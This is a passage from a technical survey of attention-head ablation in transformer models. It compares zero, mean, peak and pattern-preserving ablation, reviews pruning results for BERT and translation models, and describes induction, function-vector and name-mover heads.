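For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the best constant. The rank correlations matter more for interpretation, because exaggerating every effect by the same factor would not have changed the order of importance. With a correlation of 0.590, a researcher who picks the top few heads by zero ablation may well be studying the wrong ones.

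The other eight ninths may not be just an artefact, however. All the prompts had the same form, so a single constant could preserve everything a head contributes to handling that form, just as the mean preserves the 5.0 in the earlier example. Li and Janson's definition counts the loss of such a constant as spoofing, but someone studying how the model recognises this kind of sentence might count the constant as part of the head's function. Optimal ablation also requires a separate optimisation for every component and task, whereas zero ablation requires none.

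*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) tests a replacement constant that takes less compute to find. The paper uses "neurons" to mean the individual coordinates of each head's result before the output matrix is applied. Most of these coordinates cluster around zero, but some peak elsewhere or have two peaks. Peak ablation, also called peak activation centring, sorts a coordinate's values over a dataset into narrow bins and replaces the coordinate with the midpoint of the fullest bin. The idea is that a coordinate has a resting value when the input contains nothing relevant to it, and that setting it to this value should disturb later layers least.

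They then ablated randomly chosen coordinates, 10% more at a time, in three language models and an image classifier. These are the accuracies with half of the coordinates ablated:

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa-large | ViT (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
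| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resample (best variant) | 29.9% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 39.3% |

Zero, mean and peak ablation give similar results, as one would expect when most coordinates are near zero. Peak ablation does best in the language models, but only slightly better than mean ablation, and in OPT the difference is about as large as the variation between random selections. With 90% of the coordinates ablated in RoBERTa, zero ablation did better than peak ablation, at 11.2% against 6.4%. Resampling did by far the most damage with half the coordinates ablated. But Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels, which is harsher than taking them from another ordinary input.

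### When zeros and averages disagree

Sometimes the choice between zeros and means hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that are important for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros reduced GSM8K performance by about 41%, and replacing them with means reduced it by 36%, a gap well within the variation between samples. The drops were 60% and 55% on a test of plain arithmetic, and 1% with either method on general tasks. When a few heads have a large effect that varies with the input, both methods should detect it.

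In a hobbyist's 2026 experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B, the result depended on how a head was switched off. The hobbyist had trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12 and found a feature that was active when a word or phrase appeared for the second time. Zeroing head 3 of that layer reduced the feature's activation by 57%, which suggested a simple circuit in which one head drove the feature. Replacing the head's output with its mean instead raised the activation by 7%, and no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14% under mean ablation.

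This means the simple circuit isn't established, but it doesn't prove that head 3 is irrelevant. The mean came from the same test prompts, which all contained a repetition. If the head's output signals repetition on all of them, replacing it with the mean may preserve that signal. Using an average over text without repetitions would be a better test. The experiment covered one layer of one model. When the hobbyist ablated head 6, a second feature fell by about 30% under both methods.

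Mean ablation can also be too weak to distinguish heads. In a pilot on a small reasoning model and competition mathematics problems, *Thinking Sparks!* found that the practical versions of mean ablation often barely separated one group of heads from another. The study therefore used zero ablation, and it treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal. That interpretation is reasonable for zero ablation in general. A large effect under zero ablation that disappears under mean ablation suggests that the model relies on the head's usual output, but not on how that output varies across the dataset.

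### Changing where a head looks

A researcher can also change only a head's attention map and leave its value and output matrices working. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) disabled heads this way in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, setting every attention weight to $1/L$, where $L$ is the number of tokens. In the seven-token sentence about the dog, each token would receive one seventh of every token's value vector. The head's attention weights no longer depend on the input, but the head still copies an average of the whole sentence.

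Making a head's attention uniform removes its learned pattern and keeps information flowing, as intended. But it could increase the output of a head that normally attends mostly to the separator token. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator's value vector tends to be short, so such a head usually adds little. With uniform attention, the head instead adds an average of the value vectors of all the tokens.

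Uniform attention can also come about by mistake. A generative model hides later tokens by giving them scores of minus infinity, so it may seem that giving a head a huge negative score for *every* token would silence it. But the softmax only compares scores with one another. If all $n$ scores equal $-C$, each weight is

$$\frac{e^{-C}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{-C}}=\frac{1}{n},$$

however large $C$ is. Using minus infinity throughout gives 0/0, which is undefined. To silence a head, one has to zero the weights after the softmax, or zero the head's output.

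Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) describe this step in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*. They study retrieval-transition heads, which attend to a fact in one language while the model writes it in another. To ablate a head, they replace its entire table of scores with −10⁹, and they state that the resulting attention probabilities approach zero. As written, the procedure would instead make attention uniform, because all the scores are equal. If the replacement comes after the model has masked later tokens, it would also let the head attend to those tokens while the model reads a prompt. Patel and colleagues treated all their groups of heads in the same way, so the groups can still be compared. But the drops they report would measure the combined effect of losing a learned pattern and adding an average, rather than the effect of removing a head.

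### Keeping later attention maps fixed

When a head disappears, later heads may attend to different tokens as a result. Olsson and colleagues separate this effect from the rest by pattern-preserving ablation, which takes two runs on the same input:

1. Run the intact model and save every attention map.
2. Run it again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and force all heads to use the saved maps.

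In the second run, the missing output can change what later heads copy but not where they copy it from, whereas full ablation can change the queries, keys and values of all later heads. Freezing the attention maps also makes each head a linear function of its input. In a model without feed-forward blocks, the ablation therefore subtracts exactly the terms of the output that involve the head, apart from some rescaling by LayerNorm. The subtraction is not exact in an ordinary transformer, because the feed-forward blocks are nonlinear.

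The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues were studying illustrate the disadvantage. An induction head continues a repeated sequence. After "A B … A", it attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict B again. It usually finds that B using information from a head in an earlier layer, which records at each position the token that came before. Full ablation of the earlier head removes this information, so the induction head can no longer find the earlier B. Pattern-preserving ablation restores the induction head's attention map from the first run, so the earlier head may appear to do very little. A head can therefore score low under this method and still affect where other heads attend.

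The two versions sometimes give similar results. They did in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025), which ablated heads to test how well the models' word probabilities still predicted human reading times.

### Switching off a hidden dimension or a learned feature

A hidden dimension has no output of its own to replace, so the usual method is to edit the last step of LayerNorm, which multiplies coordinate $j$ by a learned scale $\gamma_j$ and adds a learned bias $\beta_j$. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) set both numbers to zero in the LayerNorm at the end of every layer, so the coordinate leaves each layer as 0 for every token. Zeroing only the scale would leave it at the constant $\beta_j$. Disabling one dimension this way changes 24 numbers in BERT-base, two in each of the 12 layers.

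In BERT, zeroing a coordinate's weights in the LayerNorm at the end of a layer erases everything that earlier parts of the model have written to that coordinate, because BERT normalises the running sum itself. The next attention block can write to the coordinate again, and the feed-forward block after it can read the new value before the LayerNorm at the end of that layer erases it. GPT-2 has no LayerNorm in that place, so the corresponding test zeroes weights in the last step of the feed-forward block. This stops the block from writing to the coordinate but leaves what the attention blocks put there. The BERT and GPT-2 results therefore don't measure quite the same thing. Both tests are also zero ablations, which cause a large shift on every token when the coordinate's usual value is far from zero.

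For a learned feature with activation $f_i$ and direction $u_i$, the simplest ablation subtracts its contribution from the token's vector $h$:

$$\tilde h=h-f_i\,u_i.$$

This keeps the part of $h$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Replacing the whole vector with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction would lose that part too, mixing the effect of that loss with the effect of removing the feature. Zero is a more natural value here than for a head, because a sparse autoencoder leaves most features at zero on most tokens. Zero is also the feature's peak value, in Pochinkov and colleagues' sense, while setting the feature to its mean would switch it on slightly everywhere. Spoofing is still possible. If the text is plainly about dogs and the dog feature is off, later layers receive a combination they may never have encountered in training.

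Confusing a head with a slice of hidden dimensions in code can invalidate an experiment. In GPT-2 small, the first 64 of the 768 numbers that enter the attention layer's output matrix come from the first head, but each of the 768 numbers that leave it combines contributions from all 12 heads. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found an existing program that was meant to remove a head but zeroed a slice of 64 numbers after this matrix instead of before it. This removed the layer's update to 64 hidden dimensions.

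Huang compared the faulty version with the correct one on a task in which GPT-2 small completes a repeated list of four words. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured with the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty version still changed the model's predictions, so the user could not have noticed the error from its output. Huang's remedy is to check before the experiment that the intervention zeroes the intended head's slice of the input to the output matrix and leaves the other slices unchanged.

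## Which heads matter in BERT and in translation models?

In May 2019, two groups independently reported that a trained transformer can lose a large share of its attention heads and still perform almost as well. In August, a third group found that disabling a head sometimes improves BERT's performance. Most later work on the subject extends or disputes these three studies.

Two of the studies used translation models, which have three kinds of attention. An encoder reads the source sentence, and its heads attend between source words, much as in BERT. A decoder writes the translation one token at a time. Its self-attention heads attend to the part already written, and its encoder-decoder heads attend to the source sentence, which the decoder can't access any other way. Researchers usually measure translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences the output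 shares with a human translation.

### One head at a time

Michel and colleagues tested a large English-to-French model with six layers and 16 heads per layer for each of three kinds of attention, or 288 heads in all. The intact model scored 36.05 BLEU on a set of news articles. They zeroed each of the 96 encoder heads in turn and resampled the test sentences to check whether chance could explain the change in score. Only eight heads had a significant effect at p < 0.01. Removing any one of four of them lowered the score by 0.31 to 0.53, and removing any one of the other four raised it by 0.15 to 0.24.

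Among 96 tests at that threshold, about one would pass by chance, so most of the eight effects are probably real. They are also small. Removing even the most important encoder head lowered the score by only half a BLEU point. Of the 96 removals, 71 raised the score at least slightly, but this doesn't show that 71 heads are harmful, because Michel and colleagues scored every removal on the same sentences, and a quirk of those sentences can shift many results in the same direction. In BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI, most single-head removals also changed accuracy very little, and a few increased it.

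Michel and colleagues then repeated the test on other data. They used noisy, informal text for the translation model and, for BERT, MultiNLI examples from kinds of writing missing from its training data. For both models, the effects of disabling each head on the old and new test sets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads that mattered most tended to be the same. They take this as a sign that these heads are "universally" important. But a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation, and both test sets were used to test the same trained model on the same task.

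### Removing many heads

Michel and colleagues then removed every head in a layer except the best one, leaving all other layers intact. The table shows how this changed the translation model's BLEU score.

| Kind of attention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder self-attention | −1.31 | −0.16 | +0.12 | −0.15 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
| Encoder-decoder attention | +0.24 | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −1.55 | −13.56 |
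| Decoder self-attention | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.17 | −0.04 | +0.24 |

Most layers needed only one of their 16 heads, but the last encoder-decoder layer clearly needs several. The single-head scores are slightly too high, because Michel and colleagues chose each head using the same articles on which they scored it. When they chose heads on one year's news and scored them on the next year's, BLEU fell significantly for half of the 18 layers. Six of those nine drops were under 0.7 BLEU, while the drop for the last encoder-decoder layer was 18.89.

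Disabling heads in any one layer of BERT lowered accuracy by at most 0.96 points, and none of the losses was significant at p < 0.01. The largest losses came from layers 8 and 9. A loss of 0.96 points is still about 94 extra errors on a validation set of about 9,800 examples, so the lack of significance doesn't mean there was no effect.

Michel and colleagues ranked all heads in a model by a gradient-based estimate of their importance and removed them 10% at a time, starting with the least important. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40%, roughly 58 heads in each case, without a noticeable drop in performance. On three smaller BERT tasks the limit was 50% or 60%. Performance fell sharply beyond these points, so the models depend on many of their heads, even though hardly any single head is necessary.

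*Pruning for Performance* (2025) uses the same kind of estimate more cautiously. It fine-tunes a multilingual BERT to recognise idioms and metaphors in Konkani, an Indian language, and removes only the 12 of 144 heads with an importance of exactly zero. This is a much stricter condition than being dispensable, because it means that small changes to the head's output had no effect on any example.

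The three kinds of attention in Michel and colleagues' translation model also differed in how many heads they could lose. Removing 80% of the self-attention heads in either the encoder or the decoder still left the model with a score of around 30 BLEU, but removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads ruined the translations.

### Learning which heads to keep

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, asked what the important heads do. They trained smaller models, with 48 encoder heads each, to translate English into Russian, German and French. They first estimated each head's contribution with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the predicted word's score, dividing it among the parts of the model that produced it. A few heads in each layer received a far larger share than the rest, and many of these had one of three recognisable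 roles.

| Role | Criterion | Example of a result |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The largest weight falls on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time | The largest weight averages over 0.8 in every such head |
| Syntactic | The head finds a grammatically related word at least 10% more accurately than a fixed offset does | From object to verb in film subtitles: 84%, against 46% for the offset |
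| Rare words | The head attends to the least frequent word in the sentence | One first-layer head picks the rarest word in 66% of subtitle sentences that contain an uncommon word |

Voita and colleagues found that the rare-word head had the highest relevance in the first layer of every model, and that positional heads also ranked high. Kadem and Zheng's survey incorrectly credits them with finding that positional heads were among the least important.

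Relevance scores are estimates, so Voita and colleagues also pruned the models. They multiplied each encoder head's output by a gate $g_i$ between 0 and 1 and continued training with a penalty on open gates:

$$L(\theta,\phi)=L_{\text{translation}}(\theta,\phi)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{48}\big(1-P(g_i=0\mid\phi_i)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's ordinary weights and $\phi_i$ for the settings of gate $i$. The number of open gates is a whole number, so it has no useful gradient. Voita and colleagues therefore made each gate random during training, with some probability of being exactly 0 and some of being exactly 1, and penalised the expected number of open gates. Roughly speaking, training closes the gate of any head that reduces the translation error by less than $\lambda$. By the end, nearly all gates were almost certain to be open or almost certain to be closed. The decoder's weights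 stayed fixed so that it could not compensate for the missing encoder heads.

On news text, the English-to-Russian model lost 0.15 BLEU when reduced to 10 of its 48 encoder heads. On subtitles, which have much shorter sentences, it lost 0.25 BLEU when reduced to 4. With 17 heads left, all the roles were still present. With fewer, some heads took on additional roles, and positional heads began to track grammar as well.

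Michel and colleagues held the other heads fixed when they disabled a head, whereas Voita and colleagues let the remaining heads adapt through joint training. According to *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), this difference explains much of the disagreement about whether interpretable heads matter. Tests that hold the other heads fixed mostly find little connection between a head's importance and whether it has a readable pattern, while joint training tends to leave heads with readable patterns. But the joint training result is harder to interpret, because if the heads change a lot during training, the surviving heads may not have the roles or importance they had originally.

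The two studies agree that encoder-decoder attention is important. When Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 of their model's heads, encoder heads were pruned first and encoder-decoder heads proved the most important. Encoder-decoder heads remained mainly in the decoder's upper layers, and decoder self-attention heads in its lower ones. Voita and colleagues infer that the lower layers mostly model fluency in the target language, while the upper layers mostly use information from the source. This would explain why the performance of Michel and colleagues' model collapsed when its last encoder-decoder layer had only one head.

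Extra heads seem to help a model learn, even if it can later do without them. Voita and colleagues trained new models with the same number of heads per layer as their pruned ones, and the new models scored up to half a BLEU point lower. Michel and colleagues tested the effect of removing heads from a small German-to-English model at different points in training. After one or two passes over the data, the score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so no large group of heads was dispensable. From the tenth pass on, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its score. *Losing Heads in the Lottery* (2020) reports that removing up to three-quarters of the heads of a Turkish-to-English model early in training lowered its score by only 0.1 BLEU on average, but that removing them before training lowered quality.

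### Does BERT improve without some heads?

Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of English comprehension tests. They first labelled about 400 attention maps by hand and trained an image classifier to sort the rest into five classes. Some classes were for maps with stripes, diagonals or blocks, and one was for all irregular maps. They expected to find most of the linguistically interesting heads in the irregular class, which made up between 32% and 61% of the maps, depending on the task. Because the same simple shapes recurred in many heads, they suspected that BERT had more heads than it needed.

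They then disabled heads by making their attention uniform. In every task, disabling some heads raised the score and disabling others lowered it. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are, to 1.2 points on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. Disabling the entire first layer raised the score by 3.2 points on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another.

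These gains are small when counted in examples. The MRPC validation set has 408 sentence pairs, so a gain of 1.2 points of accuracy means five more pairs classified correctly. The RTE set has 277 pairs, so a gain of 3.2 points means nine more.

A gain of five pairs could be luck. Suppose that disabling any head changes the model's answer on five borderline pairs, and each change is equally likely to correct a mistake or cause one. Each head then has a 1 in 32 chance of correcting all five, so we would expect four or five of the 144 heads to show the full 1.2-point gain even if none were harmful. The gain of nine pairs on RTE could also be luck, because disabling a whole layer probably changes many more answers. If it corrected 20 and spoiled 11, the p-value would be 0.15, even before allowing for the choice of the best result among 12 layers and seven tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues report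 only the net change and no significance tests.

Fine-tuning the same model again also changes its score. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) reports a standard deviation of 3.6 points between BERT-base runs on RTE, which is more than the gain from disabling the first layer. The same table gives a standard deviation of only 0.1 for MRPC, which would make a 1.2-point difference look large, but this figure is suspiciously small because a single MRPC pair is worth about 0.25 points. *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads* (Budhraja, Pande and colleagues, 2020) left out RTE, MRPC and STS-B because results on them tend to be noisy.

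On MRPC and RTE, disabling a random head improved performance on average, an improvement that picking the best of many heads cannot explain. But all 144 results for each task come from the same few hundred examples, so a few borderline examples could shift most of the results together. The models may also have had unusual room for improvement. Kovaleva and colleagues' BERT scored 78.6% on MultiNLI and 84.4% on QNLI, a question-answering task, while Budhraja and colleagues' BERT reached 83.7% and 91.7%.

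A better test would be to choose the heads on one set of examples and measure the gain on another. Huang considers both held-out data and a comparison with matched control heads necessary for any causal claim about a single head. In Huang's own results, for example, the selected heads at first appeared to have an advantage over random ones (p = 0.078), but a rerun with 500 examples gave p = 0.274.

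*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) studies the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Removing one of the encoder's 144 heads raised the share of correct matches CLIP retrieved by up to 1.2%, and removing all the apparently harmful heads together raised it further on several test subsets. So harmful heads may well exist, but Kovaleva and colleagues' gains are too small to establish that BERT has any.

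### Are the surviving heads special?

If certain heads hold the knowledge a task requires, repeated pruning should leave the same heads in place. Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) tested this on nine GLUE tasks in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*. They fine-tuned BERT-base five times per task, changing only the random starting values of the output layer. They then removed the least important heads and feed-forward blocks as long as the model kept at least 90% of its original score.

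The five runs agreed only weakly on which heads to keep. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.15 and 0.32, depending on the task. Agreement was weak because most heads had similarly low importance scores, so pruning could have removed almost any of them first with about equal success.

The share of heads that survived also depended on whether the feed-forward blocks were pruned. When Prasanna and colleagues kept all the blocks, 22% of the heads were enough. When they pruned the blocks too, 49% of the heads remained.

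Prasanna and colleagues next reset the surviving parts to their pre-trained weights and fine-tuned them again. On most tasks, a random selection of the same size did about as well. They also tried a selection that used as many of the rejected parts as possible. It averaged 0.67 over the nine tasks, about the same as older language models without a transformer, while a pruned BERT with random weights averaged 0.52. The rejected parts must therefore contain useful pre-trained information.

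Heads that survived all five runs were hardly any more likely than others to have irregular attention maps (a correlation of 0.015, or 0.025 after correcting for the length of the value vectors). Many had diagonal maps instead. Prasanna and colleagues take this as evidence against a linguistic explanation of the surviving heads' success. However, positional heads produce diagonal maps, and they were among the most important heads in Voita and colleagues' translation models. The two findings are therefore compatible, as long as we don't assume that a useful head must have a complicated pattern.

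Studies disagree somewhat about whether similar tasks use the same heads. *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) finds that the importance scores of BERT's heads correlate strongly between tasks of the same type. In Prasanna and colleagues' experiments, MRPC shared fewer surviving heads with QQP, another paraphrase task, than with MultiNLI. The results may differ partly because Prasanna and colleagues compared lists of surviving heads rather than scores. When most heads have nearly equal scores, a small change can move many of them on or off such a list, even if the scores correlate well.

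Budhraja and colleagues removed random heads from BERT and from translation models, then trained the models again. With half its heads removed, BERT lost less than one point of accuracy on average over four tasks. In the translation model, they also compared keeping most of the heads in the layers that Voita and colleagues had found important with removing most of the heads in those layers. Neither approach was consistently better. With half of all heads removed, the model scored 29.01 BLEU when most heads in those layers were kept and 29.35 when most were removed. With three-quarters of all heads removed, the scores were 28.48 and 28.35.

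The choice of heads may still matter. Both groups trained 144-head models to translate from English to Russian on similar amounts of data, so we can roughly compare their drops in BLEU. The table gives the change in BLEU from each group's intact model, with the full range for Budhraja and colleagues' random selections of about as many heads.

| Heads kept | Learned gates (Voita and colleagues) | Random selections (Budhraja and colleagues) |
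|---|---|---|
| about 75 | +0.02 | −0.13 to +0.29 |
| about 58 | −0.24 | −0.61 to −0.10 |
| about 36 | −0.54 | −1.14 to −0.61 |
| about 26 | −0.70 | −2.14 to −1.12 |

When 58 or more heads remain, the learned choice is no better than a typical random one. With 36 heads it is slightly better than the best random selection, and with 26 it is clearly better. The research groups trained their models differently, so the exact gaps mean little. The trend makes sense, though, because a random half of the heads will usually include some that can do each necessary job, perhaps after further training, whereas a random sixth may not.

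### Heads with a known job

A head can have a recognisable function even when the model performs just as well without it. Kovaleva and colleagues searched for heads that connect a word to its semantic roles, such as "sell" to the buyer and the goods, using 473 short sentences from FrameNet, a database in which linguists have marked these roles. They found two such heads among BERT's 144. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, both attend strongly from "agitated" to "he". But disabling either head did not reduce accuracy on any of the GLUE tasks.

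Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models don't rely on this information. That is plausible, unless either head can compensate when the other is disabled.

Researchers found something similar in Geneformer, a BERT-style model that reads gene activity in a cell instead of words. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) ranks its 324 heads by how well their attention matches known links between genes. Making attention uniform in the top five or ten heads did not change how well the model predicted the effects of switching genes off. This test removed several matching heads at once, but the score also stayed the same when the researchers zeroed the feed-forward blocks of three whole layers, so the score may not be sensitive enough to detect the loss of a few heads.

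Some of the heads that BERT relies on may match repeated words. Kovaleva and colleagues found that the BERT models for STS-B and RTE both depended on the same two heads, one in the second layer and one in the fourth. On random inputs, both heads gave high weights to words that appear in both sentences. Comparing the sentences word by word is a sensible shortcut for both tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues could not find a similar explanation for the heads that mattered in other tasks.

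Heads of this kind also appear in models used for search. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (Vast, Van Cooten et al., 2026) examines three BERT-based models that read a query and a document together to judge whether the document is relevant. In the early and middle layers, some heads connect occurrences of the same word in the query and the document. In the last layers, they connect words with related meanings. These heads are among the models' most important components according to a gradient-based measure, which is weaker evidence than an ablation but comes from a different task. In the two larger models, the most important components differed considerably between subjects, such as finance and biomedicine, while in the smallest model they were largely the same.

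A head's importance also seems to depend on its layer. Budhraja and colleagues removed all the heads from several layers of BERT and trained it again. In 14 of 16 comparisons, removing heads from the middle layers gave worse results than removing them from the same number of layers at the top and bottom. Michel and colleagues found their largest losses in BERT nearby, in layers 8 and 9, and most of the grammatical heads that Clark and colleagues identified are also nearby. These results don't show that the middle layers matter because of grammar, since removing all of a layer's heads also removes everything else they do.

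Choosing heads by their direct influence on the output selects heads in different layers. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, studied a classifier based on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. They scored each head by how strongly its output pushes towards one of the two answers and how much it contributes to the residual stream. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the last two layers, as expected, because the score ignores a head's effects through later layers. Removing the top six reduced the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from about 0.91 to 0.90 on 30,000 examples. The classifier correctly recognised 257 fewer positive cases but 50 more negative ones. Bouger and colleagues suspect that other heads compensate. They did not compare these six heads with six random ones, so it is unclear how much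 of this small loss is due to the choice of heads.

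## Which heads matter in generative language models, and what do single-head tests miss?

Researchers studying BERT and translation models mostly asked how many heads they could remove without hurting performance much. Those studying generative models have more often started with one behaviour, such as copying a phrase or naming the right person, and looked for the heads that produce it. They have identified several kinds of head this way, and have also found heads that contribute a lot to the intact model's output but can be removed with little effect, because the rest of the model compensates.

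### Induction heads

The best-known kind is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence with help from a head in an earlier layer. In "blue frog seven lamp blue", with one token per word, the two heads predict "frog" in three steps:

1. At "frog", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends one position back. It adds to the vector for "frog" the information that "blue" came just before.
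2. At the second "blue", the induction head's query matches keys that carry the information "preceded by blue". The best match is "frog", so the head attends there.
3. The induction head's value and output matrices copy what they read, which raises the logit of "frog".

None of these steps depends on what the words mean, so Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads using a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises the logit of the token it attends to.

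To measure how much such heads matter on ordinary text, Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss at the 500th token of a passage with its loss at the 50th. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. It usually falls as the model has more text to draw on. In their models, it was about 0.4 lower at the 500th token, which corresponds to a probability about 1.5 times as high. They used this improvement as their measure of in-context learning.

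Olsson and colleagues then removed heads from small models. In models without feed-forward blocks, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing induction heads also clearly reduced in-context learning in small models with feed-forward blocks. But some of the in-context learning in those models may come from interactions between attention and feed-forward blocks, so they consider the evidence that induction heads are the main cause only suggestive.

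Olsson and colleagues found further support by changing the architecture. An induction head normally needs another head in an earlier layer, so one-layer models can't have induction heads. Their modified models make each token's key a learned mixture of its own key and the previous token's key, so the earlier head is unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement too, and deeper models showed it earlier in training.

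They did not ablate heads in their largest models. In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that passed the random-token test also did more abstract things. For example, while the model read a French sentence, one attended to the word that came next in the English version. This makes it plausible that induction heads matter a lot in large models, but it doesn't test whether the models need them.

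### Function-vector heads

In-context learning can also mean picking up a task from a few examples, such as continuing "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" with "small". Function-vector heads carry information about which task the examples show. To find them, Todd and colleagues proposed in 2024 shuffling the answers in the examples so that they no longer fit any task, then replacing a single head's output with its average on intact prompts for the original task. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head's output must carry information about the task.

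Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, removed induction heads and function-vector heads from three models by replacing each head's output with an average. The first was an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters, the second had grown to the same size during training by duplicating its layers, and the third runs one block of layers twice. Because some heads score high on both tests, they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa.

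In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt performance on 19 few-shot tasks more than removing induction heads did, but removing induction heads caused a larger drop in the improvement from early to late tokens. Yin and Steinhardt had reported the same pattern in 2025. So neither group is simply more important overall, and the claim that induction heads cause in-context learning depends on which measure one uses.

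The training method also affected which heads mattered. Kapl and colleagues removed 9% of the heads and measured the damage at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. The damage from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. Late in the text, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that existed when the model had only four layers.

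### Finding a task's heads with fewer tests

Each of these searches began with an idea of what the head should do. Without such an idea, the obvious approach is to remove each head in turn. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* located the five maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B with far fewer tests by removing heads in random groups.

Each test switches off a different random selection of the model's 1,024 heads and measures its accuracy $y_i$ on the task. Let $\Phi_{ij}$ be 1 if test $i$ removes head $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $x_j$ be the change in accuracy due to removing head $j$. If the effects of different heads simply add up,

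$$y_i\approx\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{1024}\Phi_{ij}\,x_j,$$

where $\beta_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model. A hundred tests give 100 equations for 1,024 unknowns, which normally have no unique solution. The method therefore assumes that only a few heads matter for the task, and uses Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values $|x_j|$ and so sets most of them to zero. The heads with the most negative $x_j$ are the candidates. The estimates are more stable if every head is absent from about the same number of tests.

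The table compares this method with two slower ones, a greedy search and a single pass, on Llama-3.1-8B. The greedy search removes the head whose loss does the most harm, retests the remaining heads, and repeats this until it has removed five. The single pass tests each head once and picks the five whose loss does the most harm. Each figure is the number of points of accuracy the model lost when the five chosen heads were removed.

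| Method | Tests | School maths | Programming | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 5,120 | 55.4 | 20.0 | 87.5 | 59.3 |
| Single pass | 1,024 | 47.9 | 17.0 | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| Random groups | 100–200 | 48.4 | 16.0 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

On swearing, the two methods that test heads in combination both produced much more damaging sets than the single pass, which never does. But random groups came last on rhyming and, by a small margin, on programming.

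The random-group method is better at finding a damaging set than at identifying particular heads. Two heads cause most of the loss on school maths, 35 points between them. On average, 100 tests recovered only half of the top two heads found in the single pass, and 300 tests recovered two thirds. The chosen heads are also not enough on their own. In preliminary experiments, models that kept the task's heads but lost most of the others performed badly.

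Some heads mattered for nearly every task. Removing either head 29 or head 31 in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B lowered maths accuracy by 81 points. These effects can't be additive, since they sum to more than 100 points, but they would make sense if the model needs both heads. Without head 29, the model answered every question in one programming test with the same function for recognising prime numbers. The researchers filtered out such universal heads before naming heads for a task, because a head that the model needs for nearly every task isn't specific to maths, even if removing it greatly lowers maths accuracy.

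### Name movers and their backups

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small produces one whole behaviour. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, and a difference of that size makes it about 35 times as likely as the wrong name.

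They worked backwards from the output, using path patching, a counterfactual ablation that acts only along chosen routes, such as the one from a head straight to the final logits. The replacement outputs came from prompts with other names. They arrived at a circuit of 26 heads, whose main steps are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads register that the name has occurred before, and where.
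2. At the end of the prompt, S-inhibition heads read this information and reduce the attention that later heads give to "John". ("S" stands for the subject of the sentence.)
3. Three name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend mostly to "Mary" as a result and copy the name to the output.

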